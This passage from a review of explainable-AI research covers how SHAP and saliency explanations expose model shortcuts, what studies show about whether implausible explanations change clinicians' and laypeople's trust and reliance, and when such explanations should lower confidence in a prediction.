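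The attribution methods did fairly well at finding a visible shortcut when the researchers knew what to look for and chose images that contained it. For the hospital tag in the bone-age task, the researchers compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Average similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where anything above 0.75 counts as high. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

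Images without the tag are a harder test, because a user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look for images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of faulty and normal networks on images without the tag. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The researchers conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut.

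The numbers don't clearly support this conclusion. By the paper's own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so three of the methods produced noticeably different explanations for the two kinds of network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure of such differences and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. But a hospital that has bought one model usually has no normal version to compare it with, and a difference between two explanations would not by itself identify the shortcut.

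The attribution methods also produced false alarms. When an image contained the tag, they tended to highlight it even if the network was normal and ignored the tag. Such an explanation would be implausible because it was unfaithful to the network, and it might lead a user to reject a good model.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

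| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Saliency maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to only 3, the middle of the scale. The one group that rejected the faulty model had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has specified in advance, so they cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to include.

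Some shortcuts should be easier to find in tables of data, because every feature has a name. A SHAP value for "asthma" would draw attention to asthma. But a shortcut can be hard to notice when it comes from how staff record a familiar feature. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because staff entered 0 when they had not measured it or assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A SHAP explanation would list blood urea nitrogen as lowering the risk, and a doctor would probably accept it, although the model was using the decision not to test.

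*Mask of Truth* (2025), which uses SHAP among other methods, reports a similar difficulty with images of the eye. An explanation can highlight the correct part of an image while the model uses the wrong feature within it.

### Associations and causes

A model trained on records learns which features go together with an outcome under the conditions that produced those records. An expert often wants to know what would happen under different conditions. For the invented hospital, the two questions have different answers:

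P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.20

P is a probability and, as before, do() marks an intervention. The model answers the first question correctly. It cannot learn the answer to the second from these records because they contain no asthma patients whom the hospital sent home. A doctor who knows what asthma does to the lungs and has seen patients elsewhere can at least tell that the risk would be much higher.

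Doctors also know how medical records are produced, which is different from knowing what causes disease. If they had relied on physiology alone, they would have dismissed the asthma rule as an error. They recognised it as a true pattern because they knew where hospitals send patients with asthma. Likewise, the 4 am blood count makes sense only to someone who knows how a hospital works at night, however much they know about blood cells.

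Models can pick up details that experts have missed. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided continuous measurements such as age into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained their transparent model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. With exact ages, the model showed a small jump in the risk of death at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might cause the jump by changing people's activity or health insurance, but they do not know whether it is real or comes from overfitting or a correlated feature.

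An unexplained pattern like this is a reason for further research, but researchers often treat explanations as findings. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that in 42% of them, researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some claimed that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome because its attribution was positive.

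Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data with simple linear relationships. SHAP and LIME often failed to match the true effects, and sometimes got their direction wrong, even when the features were independent and the model was accurate. For SHAP, one reason is that a value reflects both the feature's effect and the person's distance from the average. In the earlier linear example, the capital gain of $2,000 was $3,000 below average and had a SHAP value of −0.06. Dividing −0.06 by −3, the distance in thousands of dollars, recovers the true effect of +0.02 per $1,000. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this correction but found that it does not fully solve the problem. They conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data but should not be used to confirm them.

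Experts can make the same mistake without using a model. Records of critically ill patients showed that blood glucose varied over 24 hours, and researchers first attributed this to the body's internal clock. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, later work showed that at least part of the variation arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients. The biological explanation had seemed reasonable, so experts had little reason to look for a fault in the data.

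## Do implausible explanations make people trust a model less?

An implausible explanation tends to lower people's stated trust in a model if they know enough to notice the problem. There is less evidence that it changes their reliance on the model, meaning how far their decisions follow it. Trust here means a stated willingness to rely on a model, which researchers measure with ratings or recommendations. A doctor, for example, can rate a system poorly and still accept its diagnosis.

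To show that implausibility itself reduces trust, an experiment has to vary plausibility and hold everything else constant. The two experiments described first did this, but with highlighted regions in images instead of SHAP values. The later studies of clinicians and SHAP mostly recorded reactions to whatever explanations the researchers had.

### Doctors, students and butterflies

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which image classifiers to recommend. The researchers told participants that each image was classified by a different model and that every model was 97% accurate. Participants saw each image with an explanation of the prediction and rated the model on a five-point scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

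The researchers made up both parts of each explanation, a highlighted image region and a faithfulness score. They drew the highlights by hand, over either the part of the image that distinguishes the two classes or an irrelevant part. The score represented the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation's simple formula gives the same or nearly the same output as the classifier. It was either extremely low (such as 0.05) or extremely high (such as 0.95). Each task had four explanations, one for every combination of plausible or implausible and faithful or unfaithful.

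In the first of three tasks, the classifiers separated male from female monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught only the students how to tell the sexes apart. In the second, the classifiers separated monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and both the students and the doctors got a lesson. In the third, the classifiers separated pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and nobody got a lesson. The doctors were therefore experts in the X-ray task and novices in the butterfly-sex task, while the students were the reverse.

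The table shows how much the average rating rose when only one property of the explanation changed. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Participants and task | Effect of plausibility, faithful | Effect of plausibility, unfaithful | Effect of faithfulness, plausible | Effect of faithfulness, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |
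| Students, butterfly sex (experts) | **1.50** | **1.05** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** |

When doctors judged X-ray classifiers, a plausible highlight raised their ratings by 1.81 points if the explanation was faithful, nearly the distance from neutral to a full recommendation, and still by 1.11 points if it was unfaithful. The same doctors hardly responded to plausibility when they judged the sex of butterflies, because they didn't know which part of the wing mattered. The students showed the opposite pattern, so the effect seems to depend on knowing the task rather than on being a doctor. A little knowledge is enough, since the students had learned about the butterflies only minutes earlier. Plausibility raised both groups' ratings by 0.95 to 1.63 points when they had learned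 to recognise viceroys.

Faithfulness had no statistically significant effect on the doctors' ratings of X-ray classifiers, but they may still have taken it into account. When the highlight was plausible, a high faithfulness score raised their rating by 0.82 points, with a p-value of 0.0026. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0014.

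The paper gives the corrected significance threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014. One of the main results, the doctors' 1.11-point response to plausibility in unfaithful explanations, has a p-value of about 0.00025, so it is significant at 0.0014 but not at 0.0001. All the results that the paper marks as significant fit a threshold of 0.0014, which suggests that only the printed threshold is wrong.

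Another result suggests that experts took some notice of faithfulness. In all four expert groups, including the two that had learned about viceroys, plausibility mattered less when the faithfulness score was low. The difference was 0.70 points for the doctors judging X-rays and between 0.16 and 0.45 for the other groups. None of the 36 tests examined this difference, so it may be due to chance.

The paper's other main claim, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, has much weaker support. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, the one in which doctors judged implausible explanations of butterfly classifiers. The students looking at X-rays had no lesson and no medical training, yet the score raised their ratings by only 0.32 and 0.09 points, which chance could easily explain. Their written comments fit the claim better. One student reported using the score for the lungs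 because there was no way to know whether the highlight was correct.

It is also unclear who counted as a layperson. According to the paper, the analysis kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images in a task, which someone guessing would do about once in 16 attempts. But the reported averages imply that the X-ray analysis kept all 22 students and the butterfly analysis kept 20 of the doctors, so the actual rule must have been looser.

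Han and colleagues regard the experts' focus on plausibility as a cognitive bias, which is a fair description of their response to unfaithful explanations. If an explanation matches the classifier on only 5% of nearby inputs, the position of its highlight reveals almost nothing about how the classifier works, so it should not have moved the doctors' ratings by 1.11 points. But the doctors had good reason to be wary when a faithful explanation highlighted an irrelevant part of an X-ray. Such a highlight suggests that the model relies on a shortcut, which an accuracy of 97% doesn't rule out.

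The paper also says that laypeople "correctly" focus on faithfulness. Even if they do focus on it, "correctly" is too generous, because a low faithfulness score is a fault in the explanation. It leaves people ignorant of how the model works, but it doesn't make the model any worse.

Each combination of properties appeared on only one image per task, so an unusual image could account for part of any difference. Real explanations are also rarely as clear-cut as hand-drawn ones, and they seldom come with a faithfulness score. Even when shown a score, some doctors preferred to look at the picture, and one described checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy".

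### Estimating accuracy after watching a system work

The participants in that experiment could not check the 97% figure themselves. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) let people observe a system's accuracy directly. They showed 60 university students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. The researchers had chosen the labels so that either 95% or 70% were right (38 or 28 of the 40). The participants could easily tell cats from dogs, so they could see every mistake.

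Some participants saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes marking the areas the classifier had supposedly used. For one group the boxes covered meaningful features such as eyes, ears and paws, and for another they mostly covered the background or nondescript patches of fur. Before the experiment, 14 people rated the boxes, and the researchers revised or dropped any whose ratings matched the intended category less than 80% of the time. Each participant was in one of six conditions, which combined two levels of accuracy with three kinds of explanation, so each condition had about 10 people.

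The researchers then measured perceived accuracy in two ways. Participants looked at 50 new photographs without labels or boxes and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. They then estimated the system's accuracy directly, from 0 to 100%.

Participants who saw meaningless boxes underestimated the system on both measures. In the prediction task, the type of explanation accounted for 28.5% of the variation in people's errors (η² = 0.285), and the group with meaningless boxes gave significantly lower answers than every other group. The effect on the direct estimates was smaller (η² = 0.130), and that group differed significantly only from participants who saw no explanation. The results did not depend detectably on whether the system was right 95% or 70% of the time.

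People did not think the system was more accurate when it showed meaningful boxes than when it showed labels alone. So in this experiment, explanations could make the system seem less accurate but not more accurate. This may be because the task was so easy that people could see for themselves when a label was right, and a sensible explanation added little.

Nourani and colleagues suggest that understanding how a system works matters more for trust than its past results. Their experiment cannot settle this, because it measured perceived accuracy, not trust. It also analysed the gap between each person's estimate of the system's accuracy and the accuracy they had observed. Someone who estimated the accuracy correctly would have a gap of zero whether the system was 95% or 70% accurate, so the analysis largely removes the influence of past results before comparing it with the influence of explanations.

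Whether the participants were wrong to lower their estimates depends on the measure. They had just seen how often the system was right, so a direct estimate of its accuracy well below that looks like a mistake. It is less clear that they were wrong on the prediction task, because a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well do worse on new photographs. Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningless explanation may faithfully describe a model. The experiment used no real classifier, so the participants' pessimistic predictions could not be tested.

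Both experiments were about people's opinions of a whole system. No one was asked to adjust the confidence score of a single prediction, which is a separate question.

### What clinicians say about SHAP

Interviews with clinicians better reflect how people use SHAP at work, but they give weaker evidence about cause and effect. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure will soon get worse.

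Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction. One was a SHAP bar chart. Another was a table of counterfactuals, which list changes in the laboratory values that would lower the predicted risk. The third was an anchor, a short rule that gives conditions under which the model predicts a high risk.

Ten of the 15 participants said that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and in the chart it did. Twelve participants ranked SHAP first. Eleven participants made positive comments about how SHAP affected their trust in the predictions, and four made negative ones.

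These reactions do not show how participants would have responded to an implausible SHAP value, because the researchers took care to avoid one. Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years of experience, checked the patient case and the explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews. The participants also saw only one case. Seven of them were confused at some point about what the SHAP chart meant, and one asked what a SHAP value was.

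Responses to the other two explanations suggest that plausibility is only part of what makes clinicians trust a prediction. Several participants objected to the counterfactuals. One cardiologist said that the sodium level of 155 in one counterfactual would be incompatible with life. That is an exaggeration, but the level is well above normal. A nurse pointed out that one can't raise a patient's haemoglobin at will. Even so, 12 participants commented positively on how the counterfactuals affected their trust and three commented negatively, similar to the numbers for SHAP.

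The anchor named two laboratory values that the clinicians already considered important, and some dismissed it because they learned nothing new from it. Only seven participants commented positively on its effect on their trust, while six commented negatively.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) asked seven intensive care doctors and seven intensive care nurses in Australia about contradictory explanations for a tool's alerts. The tool gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three main factors behind each alert. The interviewers presented two patients for whom the alert had been correct but two explanation methods disagreed. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, while the other did not list it. For the second, both methods listed the right vital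 sign but ranked it differently.

The researchers chose these explanations because they varied in accuracy, which is close to plausibility. But they recorded comments and did not measure trust in the tool separately for each explanation. The study therefore shows what clinicians consider important, but not how much an implausible explanation lowers their trust.

The clinicians' comments were mixed. Twelve of the 14 indicated that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred an explanation because it fitted "my ground truth". Yet the clinicians were not much concerned that the methods disagreed, as long as the alerts were accurate. Six indicated that they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But three clinicians worried about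 ambiguous factors, and one of them said information out of context could be enough to make a doctor less certain.

These views are compatible given the purpose of an alert, which is to prompt someone to examine the patient. A careful clinician will do that regardless of the explanation, and the examination then provides better evidence than the explanation did. In the X-ray experiment, the doctors were judging the model and had little evidence besides a highlight and a score. The Australian scenarios also contained only correct alerts, so they provide little evidence of how clinicians would react to a strange explanation of an alert they already doubted.

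### From stated trust to decisions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured both trust and reliance in a trial of 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about hypothetical patients before and after seeing a system's advice. The system gave its result alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical language. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical interpretation than with either other version.

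The trial measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is 0 if a clinician's decision does not move towards the system's recommendation and 1 if the clinician adopts it completely. A questionnaire measured trust as a score out of 40. Across the three main groups of departments, average acceptance and average trust did not always rise or fall together.

| Department | Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
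|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Trust | 26.38 | 28.92 | 30.54 |
| Medical | Weight of advice | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical | Trust | 25.05 | 28.95 | 30.90 |
| Surgical | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency | Trust | 24.50 | 29.29 | 31.36 |
| Emergency | Weight of advice | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

In surgical departments, adding SHAP values raised trust by almost four points but hardly changed weight of advice, which measures how far clinicians followed the advice. The differences across the three versions in these departments were statistically significant for trust but not for weight of advice. In emergency departments, both measures rose a good deal. The groups are small, so the figures don't prove that surgeons disregard SHAP, but they do show that a higher trust score doesn't reliably indicate greater reliance. Greater reliance isn't always an improvement either, because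 weight of advice is also high when a clinician adopts bad advice.

This trial varied how much explanation the clinicians received and in what form, but not how plausible the explanation was. The advantage of the clinical interpretation could therefore come from its content, its ordinary language or the extra information.

The format of an explanation can by itself affect trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that removes one feature at a time and records how the output changes. Members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. When the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 kept its advantage only when it was presented as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people were mainly responding to the text. A clinician who dislikes a SHAP chart may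 therefore be reacting to the chart format rather than the attributions.

Reliance also depends on what else people can see. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people followed a system's advice more often when they were given counterfactual explanations with ranges of values than when they were given no explanation. Counterfactuals with single values had no significant effect. When the researchers hid key features of the cases, the effect of the ranges disappeared, and all groups, including the one with no explanation, followed the system in most cases, perhaps because they had too little information to judge the cases themselves. If so, people who cannot check a prediction will probably rely on it whether or not its explanation makes sense.

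*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) provides more direct evidence on how disagreement with an explanation affects reliance. Whenever participants correctly relied on the model with a feature-based explanation, they had either found nothing in the explanation to disagree with or admitted that they had only a weak intuition about the outcome. This fits the idea that an implausible attribution can lead people to reject a correct prediction. But the researchers observed the disagreements rather than creating them, so the people who objected to an attribution may have differed in other ways from those who did not, such as in their knowledge of the subject.

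An experiment published in JAMA in 2023 tested whether implausible explanations protect people from a faulty model, and found no sign that they do. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without the model, they were right about 73% of the time. All of them saw a model's ratings for three possible diagnoses, and a randomly chosen half also saw heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

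A reasonably accurate model improved the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps that highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density, did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

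In the experiment by Han and colleagues, doctors rated models with implausible highlights lower, while clinicians in the JAMA experiment continued to follow such a model. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Han and colleagues asked for an opinion of the model and used highlights that were plainly in the wrong place. The JAMA clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and to object to the heat map, they would have had to notice that it highlighted bone and realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. Sarah Jabbour, who led the JAMA study, attributes the problem to clinicians having to understand what an explanation means. A SHAP chart for a tabular model with the same bias would list age by name, which should be easier to spot, but the experiment did not test whether that would have changed any diagnoses.

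## Should an implausible explanation lower confidence in a prediction?

An implausible explanation is a reason to doubt a prediction if, among predictions with the same confidence score, such explanations are more common for wrong predictions than for right ones. If they are equally common for both, the explanation is no reason to change the score. People often adjust the score without knowing which is true, as the students in the census experiment did.

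### How students used SHAP values

Weerts and colleagues asked 102 undergraduates to act like someone who checks alerts, such as warnings of possible fraud. Each student saw ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000, and judged twice whether each classification was right, first from the person's features and the model's confidence score, and then with SHAP values added.

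The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points, the researchers' limit for calling the two results equivalent. The test treated the 978 pairs of answers as independent, although each student gave about ten pairs, so the result is probably a little less certain than it looks.

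The published test statistics imply that the students changed about 136 of their 978 answers, roughly one in seven, when they saw the SHAP values. About 74 went from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 12 correct answers.

Afterwards, small groups of students wrote 22 reports on how they could have distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones. They mentioned the features most often, followed by the confidence score. They took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, and typically adjusted the score if the explanation was counterintuitive. The group that objected to the negative SHAP value for capital gain argued that it was the main reason for the low score. This implies that the score should have been higher, so an implausible contribution can raise people's confidence in a prediction as well as lower it. The students wrote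 in hindsight and may have reasoned differently during the task.

A reader can adjust for an implausible explanation in two ways. One is to cancel the odd feature's contribution, which can move the score up or down. The other is to treat the explanation as a warning about the whole prediction and lower confidence in it.

A second experiment tested whether SHAP values are more useful when they agree with intuition. In a preliminary study, 20 students estimated how each feature should affect a prediction of whether a Portuguese secondary school pupil would pass mathematics. The researchers measured how closely these estimates matched the SHAP values. In the main study, 57 people, mostly graduate and doctoral students, checked such predictions with and without SHAP values.

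SHAP values did not significantly change the participants' accuracy, and their effect did not depend significantly on how well they agreed with intuition (p = 0.61). This is only weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter, because the confidence interval was wide enough to allow a large effect in either direction and the participants had only 14 predictions to check. For most of those predictions, the SHAP values agreed strongly with intuition, so the participants saw few implausible explanations.

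The SHAP values influenced what people considered. For one pupil, the number of absences had a fairly large SHAP value, and 11 of the 29 participants who saw that value mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. Other participants rejected a contribution they disagreed with. One wrote that they gave little weight to the pupil's lack of previous failures.

Participants in both experiments were mainly students with everyday knowledge of incomes and school grades. Fraud analysts or doctors might be better at recognising which contributions are wrong.

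### When an odd explanation is evidence of an error

Suppose a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each at 80% confidence, so 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Suppose also that the explanations look implausible for 20% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones.

| Explanation | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Plausible | 64 | 12 | 84% |
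| **All** | **80** | **20** | **80%** |

Someone who sees an implausible explanation should lower their confidence from 80% to 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds:

odds after = odds before × (rate among right predictions / rate among wrong predictions) = 4 × (0.20 / 0.40) = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. If explanations looked implausible for 20% of both the right and the wrong predictions, the ratio would be 1 and confidence should stay at 80%. If implausible explanations were more common among right predictions, seeing one should raise confidence. That could happen if the model was most accurate when it used a pattern experts didn't know about.

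The table also shows that a plausible explanation should raise confidence to 84%. People who lower their confidence after an implausible explanation but never raise it after a plausible one will be underconfident on average. In this example, their average confidence would be 77%, although the model is right 80% of the time.

Testing whether implausible explanations are a sign of error requires comparing predictions with the same confidence score. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a score of 90% and 100 with a score of 60%, and the scores match its accuracy. Explanations look implausible for 10% of the predictions at the higher score and 50% at the lower score, whether or not the prediction is right. Implausible explanations then accompany 39 of the 150 right predictions (26%) and 21 of the 50 wrong ones (42%). The rates differ only because both implausible explanations and wrong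 predictions are more common at the lower score. Reducing a score of 60% because of an implausible explanation would therefore count the same uncertainty twice.

SHAP values depend only on the person's features, the model and the reference data, so they cannot improve a score that already equals the true probability given all of those features. A calibrated score may not equal that probability. For example, a model that gives every patient the hospital's average death rate is calibrated, but it ignores everything that distinguishes one patient from another.

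An implausible explanation can justify lower confidence in a prediction if it reveals that the model has misused its features, or if the expert knows something that the features don't contain. The doctors in the pneumonia project knew that patients with asthma had received intensive care, so they could tell that the predicted risk would be too low for any asthma patient sent home. Knowing that a suppressor variable is unrelated to the outcome is not a reason to lower confidence if the model already uses the variable correctly.

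A good reason to doubt a prediction should lower confidence only to the level the other evidence supports. If two outcomes are equally common and a model gives one of them an 80% probability based purely on noise, confidence in that outcome should fall to 50%. Lowering it to 20% would treat the noise as evidence for the other outcome.

### Why subtracting the odd contribution can backfire

In the earlier example, the simplest suppressor model correctly predicts an outcome of 3 by adding X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. An expert who knows that X₂ is unrelated to the outcome might subtract its interventional SHAP value of 2 and get 1, which is wrong. Subtracting the conditional SHAP value of 1.25 instead would give 1.75, which is also wrong.

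The harm extends beyond this case because subtracting the interventional SHAP value of X₂ always leaves X₁, which differs from the outcome by X₂. If the outcome and X₂ both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than predicting 0 for everyone. A new model trained on X₁ alone would predict half of X₁ to allow for the noise in it, and its average squared error would be 0.5. An expert with a good reason to exclude X₂ should therefore retrain the model without it instead of subtracting its SHAP value.

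The same mistake could cause a false alarm in the blood pressure example. Cancelling the −12.5 from age would raise the 75-year-old's score from 0 to 12.5 and make a patient with a normal reading for their age look high-risk.

In some models, it is right to subtract a feature's odd-looking SHAP value from the prediction. Suppose a linear model accidentally gives weight to a feature that is independent of both the outcome and the other features. The feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the unwanted part of the prediction, so subtracting it makes the model more accurate. For the invented hospital's asthma patients, subtraction moves the prediction in the right direction but not far enough. The SHAP values look equally odd in all these cases, so the expert can't use them to decide whether to subtract.

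### Does implausibility predict errors?

The 20% and 40% rates were invented. Researchers have measured similar relationships in image and text models. It is easier to say what a sensible explanation would highlight in an image or a text than in a table of data.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, studied models that answer questions about images. Their main analysis covered 4 million predictions about computer-generated scenes in which the objects relevant to each question were known. They counted an explanation as plausible if it ranked image regions in roughly the order of their true relevance. They also measured faithfulness by how the model's confidence changed when they kept or removed the regions that the explanation ranked highest.

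Plausibility predicted correct answers only when explanations were faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer was about 90% when plausibility was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness, which makes sense because an unfaithful explanation reveals little about how the model reached its answer. For example, an odd SHAP value that changes when the software draws a new sample is a poor reason to doubt the prediction.

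The gap between 90% and 12.5% exaggerates how much a typical implausible explanation should matter, because these figures are the ends of fitted curves and most explanations lie between them. The analysis also did not compare predictions with the same confidence score, so the score may already have reflected some of the gap. In addition, it combined ordinary test questions with questions from a different distribution, on which the models did much worse (a standard model's accuracy fell from 71% to 37%). If explanations were also less plausible for the unfamiliar questions, part of the gap would come from the type of question.

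Comparisons between whole models give less support for treating implausible explanations as a warning. Ying and colleagues tried to predict each model's accuracy on the unfamiliar questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. Adding the model's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.907, but adding measures of plausibility and faithfulness instead left it almost unchanged at 0.861. Similarly, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, training image classifiers directly on their explanations raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

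*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) tests the Bayesian question more closely. Ye and Durrett trained a second program to predict whether a language model's answer was right. For question answering, they first gave the program the model's own probabilities and simple properties of the text. They then added SHAP values, grouped by the kind of word they belonged to, such as proper nouns in the question. This shows whether attributions contain information about errors that is missing from the confidence score.

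| What the language model had to do | Program's accuracy without SHAP | Program's accuracy with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a text with a misleading sentence added | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Answer trivia questions from web pages | 71.2% | 71.8% |
| Answer questions that may need several steps of reasoning | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| Decide whether a sentence answers a question | 74.0% | 74.2% |
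| Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 71.8% | 73.5% |

SHAP values clearly helped when someone had planted a misleading sentence, probably because such sentences caused one kind of mistake, which left a recognisable pattern in the attributions. The other gains were small. Programs trained on the misleading sentences did not work well on the other question sets, and vice versa, so a pattern that reveals one kind of error may not reveal another.

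The program also had an advantage over a human expert, because it learned what errors look like from 500 examples with known answers. An expert relies on an idea of what the model ought to use, which may have little to do with where the model fails. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) gives an example of this difficulty from two models that flag biased news. One model's SHAP values for individual words tended to be larger when it wrongly flagged a text than when it was right, while the other model's tended to be smaller. Someone who learned from the first model to distrust large SHAP values would be misled by the second.

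Expert ratings of medical explanations do seem to be related to model errors. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists assessed explanations of a model's findings on chest X-rays. The explanations were saliency maps, written text or both. The radiologists rated how clinically correct the information in each explanation was, which is close to rating its plausibility. They gave much lower ratings when the model's finding was wrong.

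Part of this link between wrong predictions and implausible explanations is almost unavoidable when the explanations are written. A text that describes signs of pneumonia in a patient who has none will contain false statements, so the radiologist detects the error by looking at the X-ray. A SHAP chart contains no such statements about the patient. The researchers also selected cases to include the full range of ratings, with the model right 70% of the time, so the study can't provide the natural rates needed for Bayes' rule.

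*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found that when a language model classified a text wrongly, its written explanation included more words that a simpler classifier weighted against the model's answer than when it classified a text correctly. These explanations were written justifications, not feature attributions, so the result may not apply to SHAP.

A correct prediction can have an unusual explanation. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a question about an image by using the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had looked at the players. Either the court or the players provided enough information to answer the question. A viewer who trusted the answer less because the model didn't use the players would have doubted a sound prediction.

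An organisation can measure the rates for its own model by having experts judge how plausible the explanations are before they know the outcomes, then comparing error rates among predictions with similar scores. This takes a fairly large sample. With the invented rates, 100 predictions would include 24 implausible explanations, and the 67% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from 80%. With 1,000 predictions, the margin would be about 6 points.

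### Do people lower their confidence when they should?

In the JAMA experiment that Malcom and Smith describe, the heat maps that highlighted low bone density gave clinicians a good reason to disregard the biased model. A prediction based on age alone is very weak evidence of whether a particular 85-year-old has pneumonia. A clinician who recognised this should have gone back to the symptoms, test results and X-ray.

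Clinicians who did so consistently would have been as accurate as they were without the model. Instead, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points with heat maps and by 11.3 points without them. The estimated benefit of the heat maps was about 2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with their recovering more than half of the lost accuracy or making the loss slightly worse. The experiment does show that clinicians as a group did not discount the biased predictions nearly enough.

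The 85 doctors and medical students in the study by Kayser and colleagues responded more to poor explanations. They tended to reject the model's finding when its explanation contained many errors, which helped them when the finding was wrong but hurt them when it was right, as one would expect from people who treat an odd explanation as evidence of an error. The response was weaker when the explanation was only written text.

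Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested how people respond to implausible scores and explanations in hiring (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 2026). In their online experiment, 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from a supposed algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% lower than the applicant's true suitability, which the researchers had established in a pilot study.

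Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. The charts resembled SHAP charts, but the researchers made them by hand. For the inaccurate scores, they shifted the bars downwards too. One chart showed an applicant's above-average final grade and fluent English as lowering the score, an error that participants could have noticed by comparing the chart with the CV.

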